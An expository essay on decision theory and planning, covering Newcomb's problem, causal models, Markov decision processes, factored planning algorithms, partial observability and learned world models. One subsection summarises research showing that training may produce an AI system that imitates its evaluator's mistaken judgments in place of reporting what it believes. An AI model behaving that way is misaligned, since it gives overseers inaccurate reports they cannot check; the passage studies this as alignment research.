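Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use when calculating expected utility. *Evidential decision theory* uses P(outcome | act), which treats the act as evidence about the outcome. *Causal decision theory* uses the probability that the act would bring the outcome about, written in one version as P(outcome | do(act)). An act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls such an act "auspicious but not efficacious".

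Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, says that the evidential formula would have people manipulate barometers to prevent storms. Evidentialists can reasonably reply that if you push the needle, you know you pushed it, so a high reading is no evidence about the weather. Evidential and causal decision theory give different advice only when an act remains evidence of something it does not cause, even when you know why you are doing it. Robert Nozick published such a case, *Newcomb's problem*, in 1969.

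You are offered a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and you can take both or only the closed one. Yesterday a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. Suppose you care only about the average amount of money you get. With the evidential formula, taking only the closed box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. With the causal formula, your choice doesn't change the chance that the million is there, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more.

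The usual argument for taking both has three premises:

1. Your choice cannot change what is in the closed box.
2. Whether the box is full or empty, you get $1,000 more by taking both.
3. If one option gives you more in every situation that your choice cannot affect, you should take it.

The argument for taking only the closed box also has three:

1. On average, people who take only the closed box get $900,000 and people who take both get $101,000.
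2. You know this before you choose.
3. If you know that people who choose one option do better on average than people who choose another, you should choose the option that does better.

The story guarantees the first two premises of each argument, so the dispute is about the general principles that follow them.

Evidentialists reject the principle that you should take whatever gives more in every situation. They say it is safe when your choice is no evidence about which situation you are in, but here your choice is strong evidence. If you take both boxes, you should be 90 percent sure that the closed one is empty. Some people who would take both boxes also reject the principle. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells give counterexamples to it and defend taking both boxes on other grounds.

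Causal theorists reply that comparing average winnings means comparing people who were offered different amounts. The closed box held a million dollars for nine in ten of those who took only that box, but for only one in ten of those who took both. Among people whose closed boxes held the same amount, those who took both always left with $1,000 more. Comparing the overall averages is like comparing 58 and 72 percent in the drug records when the marker is a gene.

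I find Pearl's further claim, that causal models have settled the debate, too strong.

 

Those models give the causal theory an exact formula, but they do not show that someone facing Newcomb's problem ought to use it. An intervention cuts a choice off from its usual causes, but the predictor is reliable only because it can detect those causes. To treat your own choice as an intervention, you have to regard yourself as an exception to the predictor's record. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* discusses a related proposal, that evidentialists who treat their options as interventions will reason as causal theorists do, because an intervention is independent of everything it does not affect. Stern objects that this independence can fail for an agent who already has evidence about something the choice will influence.

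### Causal influence diagrams and AI agents

Researchers now use causal influence diagrams to study AI agents. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language models draw one before acting. With this method, GPT-4o refused 47 percent of risky coding tasks, compared with 31 percent with a standard safety prompt. Other researchers use the diagrams to prove what training can and cannot guarantee.

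Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether developers can train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things the developers cannot check. An honest answer is the one the system considers most probable. Friedl and colleagues represent each change in the system's environment as an intervention. In one of their examples, an AI weather reporter learns that its wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". As in the barometer example, the reading no longer depends on the weather, so a capable system should stop relying on it.

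An example about computer code illustrates their main result. An AI system labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and an engineer rewards each label that matches the engineer's own judgment. During training, the code is simple enough that the engineer is always right. The system could learn to give the label it believes is correct or the label the engineer would give. Both policies earn the maximum reward on every training example, so the rewards cannot favour either one.

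Suppose the system is then given 100 faulty programs whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the system recognises the bugs, the honest policy labels all 100 as faulty, while the policy of imitating the engineer labels them all as correct. The theorem generalises this to any evaluator who is always right in training but would be wrong in some other circumstances. If the training method does not favour any of the systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator.

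The theorem establishes only that this may happen and gives no estimate of how often. It also does not rule out methods that use more than behaviour, such as examining a system's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, which may not hold for very advanced systems.

They prove a stronger result for evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the system can learn the pattern in those mistakes, imitating the evaluator earns a higher reward than honesty, and every optimal system will imitate the evaluator.

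## Expected values over successor distributions

An agent that can predict the effects of its actions can choose among them by averaging the value of the states each action may lead to. If it acts only once, this is the doctor's calculation from the clinic. If it acts repeatedly, each action also affects which choices come next, so a state's value must include whatever the agent can still gain from there.

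The usual model of repeated choice is the *Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

- The *states* describe everything that matters about the situation at one moment.
- The *actions* are the agent's options.
- The *successor distribution* P(s'|s,a) gives the probability that state s' comes next if the agent intervenes by taking action a in state s.
- The *reward* R(s,a) is the utility the agent gets at that step.
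- The *discount factor* γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.95, a reward fourteen steps away counts about half as much as one now.

If V(s') is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s' onward, then taking action a in state s is worth

R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), summed over the possible next states s'

For the best achievable V, V(s) in every state equals the largest value of this expression over all actions. Calculating that maximum from a current estimate of V is a *backup*. *Value iteration* starts from any estimate and repeats the backup for every state. At γ = 0.95, each round shrinks the largest error by at least 5 percent, so 90 rounds reduce it to under 1 percent of its original size. Solving a decision tree from its end uses the same averaging and maximizing, but the tree repeats a situation on every branch where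 it occurs, while value iteration needs only one value for each state.

The Markov assumption is that once you know the present state, knowing the past doesn't help you predict the future any better. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, an online copy of a 1999 survey, point out that this is a property of the model, not of the world. If a robot's next position depends on its last two positions, you can make the assumption true by adding the previous position to the state, though this makes the model larger.

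### From Pearl's book to planning

The table of contents of Pearl's 1988 book lists decision trees and influence diagrams but not Markov decision processes. Richard Bellman had formalised these processes in the 1950s, and mainly operations researchers studied them. Most AI planning programs assumed that the agent knew its starting state and could predict every effect of its actions exactly.

A year after Pearl's book, Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation*, used a probabilistic network to represent both how causes produce effects and how facts tend to persist. In such a network, now called a *dynamic Bayesian network*, each variable appears twice, once for the present and once for the next moment, and arrows run from the present copies to the next ones. Their companion paper, *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (1989), gives a fast procedure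 for calculating how likely the consequences of a set of events are.

Davidson and Fehling's *A Structured, Probabilistic Representation of Action* (2013, a reissue of a 1990s paper) builds directly on Pearl's networks. In its example, a robot has to take an object from an office without setting off the alarm. The model of the "pick up" action covers only its direct effects, such as where the object ends up and whether the noise triggers the sound sensor. The program works out the indirect effects from a separate network of relations that hold in every state, such as the one between the sensors and the alarm. Davidson and Fehling rejected a full transition table because it would be daunting to fill in and would hide which facts are unrelated.

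The 1999 survey by Boutilier, Dean and Hanks brought these lines of work together. It showed that most planning problems in AI are special cases of Markov decision processes, and that networks can describe them compactly.

### One small table per variable

In a *factored model*, the state is a list of variables and the successor distribution is a product of small tables:

P(s'|s,a) = the product, over the variables, of P(xᵢ' | the present values of Xᵢ's parents, a)

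Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations. A full table for one action needs 1,023 probabilities for each present combination, since the last follows from the others, or 1,047,552 in all. If the variables' next values are independent of each other given the present state, a factored model needs far fewer. It needs 10 × 2² = 40 if each variable has two parents, and 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 if each depends on all ten.

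The survey's running example is a robot that moves around five locations, fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a laboratory with five levels of tidiness. With four more yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot has coffee, there are 400 states. To model moving to the next location, a full table of transition probabilities needs 159,600 numbers and the factored model needs 48. The robot's next location depends only on where it is now, and the mail depends only on whether some has already arrived. The tables include events the robot doesn't control, such as new mail arriving with probability 0.2.

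The saving shrinks when an action's effects are correlated. Suppose that when the robot leaves the hallway, it spills its coffee with probability 0.3, and that it drops the mail only if it spills the coffee, and then with probability 0.5. It loses both with probability 0.15. Separate tables would give 0.3 for losing the coffee and 0.15 for losing the mail, and multiplying these gives only 0.045. The modeller fixes this by adding an arrow from coffee to mail within the next time step.

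A dynamic network also needs a table for every variable that an action leaves alone, to record that it doesn't change. The older planning notation, which lists an action's possible outcomes, avoids this because whatever an outcome doesn't mention stays the same. But outcome lists grow quickly. If a robot sprays ten parts and paints each successfully with probability 0.9, independently of the others, there are 1,024 outcomes to list, whereas the network needs only ten numbers to describe them.

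### Which probabilities a backup needs

Suppose a delivery robot can make a trip, after which its battery will be fine with probability 0.9 and its parcel will have been delivered with probability 0.7. Let b be 1 if the battery is fine and 0 otherwise, let d be 1 if the parcel has been delivered and 0 otherwise, and let the value of the next state be V = 2b + 10d. The expected value is 2 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.7 = 8.8. This holds whether or not the two facts are related, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

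Now add a bonus of 5 if the battery is fine *and* the parcel has arrived. If the two are independent, this happens with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the bonus adds 3.15 and the total is 11.95. But suppose that delivery succeeds with probability 0.75 if the battery is fine and 0.25 if not. The overall chance of delivery is still 0.7, but the chance of both is now 0.675:

| Battery | Parcel | Probability | Value |
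|---|---|---|---|
| fine | delivered | 0.675 | 17 |
| fine | not delivered | 0.225 | 2 |
| flat | delivered | 0.025 | 10 |
| flat | not delivered | 0.075 | 0 |

The bonus now adds 3.375, for a total of 12.175. A planner therefore needs joint probabilities only for variables that appear together in a term of V.

A planner that considered only the most likely successor would value the trip at 17. It would choose the trip over an alternative worth 14 for certain, and do about 1.8 worse on average.

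### A backup without listing the states

Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, an online copy of a 2003 paper, turn this observation into an algorithm. Their example is an administrator who looks after a ring of computers and can reboot one at each step. A rebooted machine will certainly work at the next step. For any other machine, the probability of working depends on its own state and that of its neighbour on one side:

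| | Neighbour is working | Neighbour has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is working | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Machine has failed | 0.0475 | 0.0238 |

The reward is 1 for each working machine and γ is 0.95. Suppose there are four machines, each has the one before it as its neighbour (machine 1 has machine 4), and only machine 2 has failed. One backup goes as follows:

1. Write V as a weighted sum of small functions. Here each function is 1 if a particular machine is working and 0 if not, and each has an illustrative weight of 10.
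2. For each function, look up the parents of the variables it uses. Whether machine 3 works next depends only on machines 2 and 3.
3. Average the function for every combination of those parents' values. This step is the *backprojection*, and for machine 3 it produces the four numbers in the table above.
4. Read off the entries for the present state. If the administrator does nothing, they are 0.95, 0.0475, 0.475 and 0.95, which add up to 2.4225.
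5. Multiply by the weight and by γ, then add the reward of 3. Doing nothing is worth 3 + 0.95 × 24.225 = 26.0.
6. Repeat for the other actions, each of which changes one machine's entry to 1. Rebooting machine 2 is worth 35.1, rebooting machine 3 is worth 31.0, and rebooting machine 1 or 4 is worth 26.5.

The administrator should reboot machine 2. The second-best choice is a machine that still works, because its neighbour's failure puts it in danger.

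The calculation doesn't require listing the 16 states, because when we average the function for machine 3, the probabilities for the other machines add up to 1 and drop out. With 40 machines there are about a trillion states, but the backprojections for "do nothing" fill only 40 tables of four numbers each.

One method chooses the weights that make V as low as possible overall while keeping it at least as high as its backup for every state and action. With 40 machines, that gives 41 × 2⁴⁰ conditions. Guestrin and colleagues replace these conditions with a check on the largest violation in any state. Because the violation is a sum of functions of a few variables each, a program can maximize it over one machine at a time, much as inference in a network sums out one variable at a time. The amount of computation depends on how the functions' variables overlap.

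On a ring, the running time of a related algorithm grew roughly with the cube of the number of machines, and the experiments reached more than 10⁴⁰ states. The answers are approximate, because the true V is seldom a sum of small functions. On a ring of eight machines, with functions of neighbouring pairs, V was wrong by about 10 percent and the resulting policy earned 6 percent less than the best one. Nobody can calculate the true V for large networks, but there is still a bound on the policy's loss. If β is the largest gap in any state between the estimated V and its backup under the final policy, the policy earns at most 2γβ / (1 − γ) less than the best one. At γ = 0.95 the bound is 38β, so a gap of 0.1 gives a bound of 3.8.

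A poorly chosen approximation can also lead the planner to bad policies. In *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, Koller and Parr (2000) describe an agent that can move left or right along four positions, the middle two of which give a reward of 1. Their planner starts with the policy "always go right" and fits a smooth curve to the values, giving most weight to the positions this policy visits most. The policy almost never visits the far left, so the curve is badly wrong there, and the planner switches to "always go left." The next fit is badly wrong at the far right, so the planner switches back, and it alternates between the two policies forever. With equal weight on all four positions, it finds the best policy in two rounds.

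### Trees, diagrams and sums

Probability tables often contain repeated entries. When the coffee robot tries to make a delivery, the table for whether a coffee request remains open has 20 rows but only three distinct cases. If the robot is in the office with coffee, the request stays open with probability 0.05. Otherwise, an open request stays open, and if there is none, a new one arises with probability 0.2. A small decision tree can represent these cases, including any independence that holds only for some values of the variables.

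In *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations* (2000), Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt store V as a tree too. States at the same leaf share a value, so the program does one backup per leaf instead of one per state. But a tree repeats a whole branch whenever two different conditions lead to the same result. In *Optimal and Approximate Stochastic Planning using Decision Diagrams* (2000), Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues merge the repeated branches, which turns the tree into a *decision diagram*.

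In a small version of their factory problem, eight yes-or-no variables describe two parts, and the reward is 10 if the parts are connected and painted, and 5 if they are only connected. With one step to go and γ = 0.9, bolting the parts together has only five possible values across all 256 states: 18.1, 9.05, 8.1, 4.05 and 0. Larger versions gave these results:

| Yes-or-no variables | States | Tree nodes | Diagram nodes | Time with diagrams |
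|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 131,000 | 9,444 | 1,220 | 14 seconds |
| 19 | 524,000 | 21,226 | 1,597 | 19 seconds |
| 25 | 34 million | 186,799 | 9,215 | 127 seconds |
| 35 | 34 billion | not run | 162,182 | 3,676 seconds |

State-by-state value iteration took 895 seconds on the first problem and 4,579 on the second, and it ran out of memory on larger ones. The tree method took over 15 hours on the third, but Hoey and colleagues caution that differences in programming make the times for the tree and diagram methods hard to compare.

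Diagrams can also give approximate answers by merging leaves with similar values. On a problem with 28 variables, merging leaves within 4 percent of each other cut the time from 287 seconds to 82, and merging within 9 percent cut it to 5. Merging within 1 percent took 672 seconds, longer than the exact method, because merging takes time.

Trees and diagrams work poorly when nearly every state has its own value. One example is a row of switches that gives a reward only when all of them are on. You can turn on a switch only if all the ones before it are on, and doing so turns those off. The best plan counts through every binary number, so each state is a different distance from the reward. With 12 switches, Hoey and colleagues' diagrams took almost ten times as long as listing the states. Guestrin and colleagues' method found the best policy quickly with a weighted sum of one function per switch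 plus a constant, which is enough to rank binary numbers. A diagram with k leaves can represent k values, while a weighted sum of k yes-or-no functions can represent up to 2^k.

On another test, designed to suit diagrams, both methods found the same policy, but the diagram method was faster. It also builds the structure automatically, whereas someone has to choose the functions for a weighted sum.

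### Why the structure fades

V can be complex even when the network is sparse. In the ring of four computers, whether machine 3 works at the next step depends on machines 2 and 3. Two steps ahead it depends on machines 1, 2 and 3, and three steps ahead on all four. Hoey and colleagues describe influence as tending to "bleed" through the network over time. Koller and Parr write that V will eventually depend on every variable that affects a reward, directly or indirectly, and usually in no orderly way.

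Choosing the best action makes the variables interact even sooner. In the example, the value of each reboot was a sum with one term per machine, but the maximum of several such sums usually can't be written that way. The administrator can reboot only one machine, so whether to reboot machine 2 depends on which others have failed.

Hardness results show that no representation can avoid this in general. A program can solve an ordinary Markov decision process in time polynomial in the number of states, but a factored model can describe exponentially many states compactly. In 1997 Michael Littman proved that planning in such compactly described problems is complete for exponential time. This rules out a fast general method without any unproven assumption, whereas the NP-hardness of inference rules one out only if P ≠ NP. Eric Allender and colleagues later showed that, under standard assumptions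 in complexity theory, some factored problems have no compactly describable policy that is even approximately optimal.

These results concern the hardest cases, and policies are sometimes simple even when V isn't. For a ring of computers around a central server, Guestrin and colleagues' program found a policy that amounts to rebooting the server if it has failed and otherwise rebooting another failed machine.

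### Sampling successors

A program can also estimate the average by drawing successors at random and averaging their values. This is easy with a factored model, because the program draws each variable from its own table. In the battery example, with the bonus and the dependence, the value of a successor has a standard deviation of about 7.1. The typical error is therefore 0.71 for an average of 100 draws and 0.07 for an average of 10,000, so reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many draws. The error depends on how widely the values vary, not on the number of states, which makes sampling attractive for huge problems.

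Sampling has two weaknesses that matter for decisions:

- It can miss rare disasters. If one trip in a thousand causes a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 10, enough to rule out most trips. But 100 draws will miss the disaster altogether about 90 percent of the time.
- It makes the chosen action look too good. If ten actions are all really worth 12.175 and the program takes 100 draws for each, the highest of its ten averages will be about 13.3. The winner is usually an action that was lucky in the draws.

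When the program plans several steps ahead, the second error carries into the backup for the previous step. In 1999 Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng proved that sampling can find a nearly optimal action with a number of draws that doesn't depend on the number of states but grows exponentially with the number of steps the program looks ahead. With ten actions and 100 draws for each, looking three steps ahead takes a billion draws.

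The tables may also be learned from experience, in which case they contain errors that drawing more samples from them will not remove. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, Kearns and Koller analyse an agent that knows the graph but has to learn the numbers. Each step adds one observation to the table of every variable. The agent can therefore predict well in a state it has never seen, because it has seen each part of that state before. They prove that the agent can act nearly optimally after a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of table entries, not the number of states.

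Kearns and Koller's guarantee is weak in practice. Their proof requires the accuracy of each entry to rise with the fourth power of the number of steps the agent plans for, and the number of observations needed rises with the square of the accuracy. Doubling the planning horizon therefore multiplies the observations per entry by 256, though real problems may need far fewer. They also assume that a good planning method is available.

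### When the agent can't see the state

The coffee robot can't tell whether there is mail unless it is in the mailroom, and its sensor makes mistakes even there. If mail is present, the sensor reports it with probability 0.92. If there is none, it still reports mail with probability 0.05. An agent in this position faces a *partially observable* Markov decision process and has to act on its *belief*, a probability for every state. After it takes action a and observes o, its new belief is

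b'(s') = α P(o|s') Σ P(s'|s,a) b(s), summed over the present states s

where α makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum is the prediction from the past and P(o|s') is the evidence from the present, so this is Pearl's π times λ on a chain of states.

Suppose the robot is in the mailroom and thinks there is mail with probability 0.2. If the sensor reports mail, the probability rises to 82 percent. If it reports none, the probability falls to 2 percent, though by the next step the chance of a new delivery brings it back up to almost 22. Before checking, the robot's successors are therefore two beliefs, one with probability 0.224 and the other with probability 0.776. The value of an action is now

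R(b,a) + γ Σ P(o|b,a) V(b'), summed over the observations o

If collecting mail has a utility of 10 and reaching into the box has a utility of −3, reaching in without checking has an expected utility of 10 × 0.2 − 3 = −1, so the robot shouldn't do it. If it checks first and reaches in only after a report of mail, its expected utility is 0.224 × (8.21 − 3) = 1.17, before discounting. This gain is the value of information, as in the example of the doctor's tests. The planner doesn't need a separate rule for when to check, because checking is another action that leads to different beliefs.

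Planning over beliefs is a much larger problem than planning over states. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 states, but a belief assigns a probability to each state, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For an unlimited number of steps, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy yields more than a given reward.

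### Learned world models

Most modern systems that plan with a successor distribution learn it from data with a neural network. Researchers often call the result a *world model*, a term they use loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term can refer to a model of how states change, a video generator or a learned simulator, and that even an agent's policy can be seen as containing an implicit model.

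*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition based on the partially observable Markov decision process. Under this definition, a world model represents the hidden state, how observations arise from it and how the agent's interventions change it. A network that generates realistic driving videos would not qualify if it couldn't predict what happens when the driver brakes.

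Dreamer, a system Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in 2023, learns such a model. It compresses what the agent sees into a list of discrete variables and learns to predict the next list from the past and the chosen action. It then trains its policy on sequences drawn from the model instead of the real environment. It learned to find diamonds in Minecraft this way, without human examples. Its predicted variables are independent given a summary of the past, as in a simple factored model, but each can depend on the whole summary. The model therefore lacks the sparse arrows that made Guestrin and colleagues' backprojection take little computation, and Dreamer relies on sampling.

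Small errors add up over long sequences. If a model predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time, it gets fifty steps in a row right only about 60 percent of the time. A planner also tends to choose plans that rely on the model's errors, for the same reason that the best-looking of ten sampled actions is usually overrated. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can pass through a wall, the planner's shortest route will go through it.

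### Must a capable agent contain such a model?

Many successful agents learn a policy directly and never build a successor distribution explicitly. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that they must still learn one if they come close enough to optimal performance on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals. Anyone who can query such an agent's policy can calculate an approximate successor distribution from its choices.

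The proof works by offering the agent alternatives. Suppose a robot's attempt to open a door succeeds with probability 0.9. We ask it to make 100 attempts and lets it choose between two goals, such as "at most 89 successes" and "more than 89". An ideal agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve:

| Threshold | Chance of at most this many | Chance of more | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
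| 89 | 42% | 58% | more |
| 90 | 55% | 45% | at most |
| 91 | 68% | 32% | at most |

The choice switches at 90, so the probability of success must be about 0.9. An imperfect agent that always achieves at least 80 percent of the best possible chance could choose wrongly at 90 but not at 89 or 91, so its choices still give an estimate within about one percentage point. Estimates improve as the agent gets better or the goals get longer.

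The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions. The result still holds for agents that randomize, though the estimate is worse, and for agents less general than the original proof required. But if all states look the same to the agent, nobody can recover the transition probabilities from its behaviour.

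One objection is that the premise already contains much of the conclusion. An agent that reliably chooses the likelier of two counts must in some sense know the probability, and the 2026 paper notes that the goals in the original proof don't require the agent to move around intelligently. The theorem would not apply to a robot that could cook and clean very well but was bad at betting on how often a door opens. It also doesn't apply to an agent that only needs to pick the better of two actions right now, because the agent can do that without knowing how much better one is.

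Here, "contain" means that the information can be recovered from the policy. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses it to predict successors and average their values. An agent that looked up the best action for every goal in an enormous list would satisfy the theorem without any planning. Experiments on an agent's choices alone can't show whether it looks ahead, because that depends on its internal workings.

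Even so, the result implies that if an environment is too complex for an agent to learn accurate transition probabilities, no model-free training method can make that agent good at the full range of goals in the proof.
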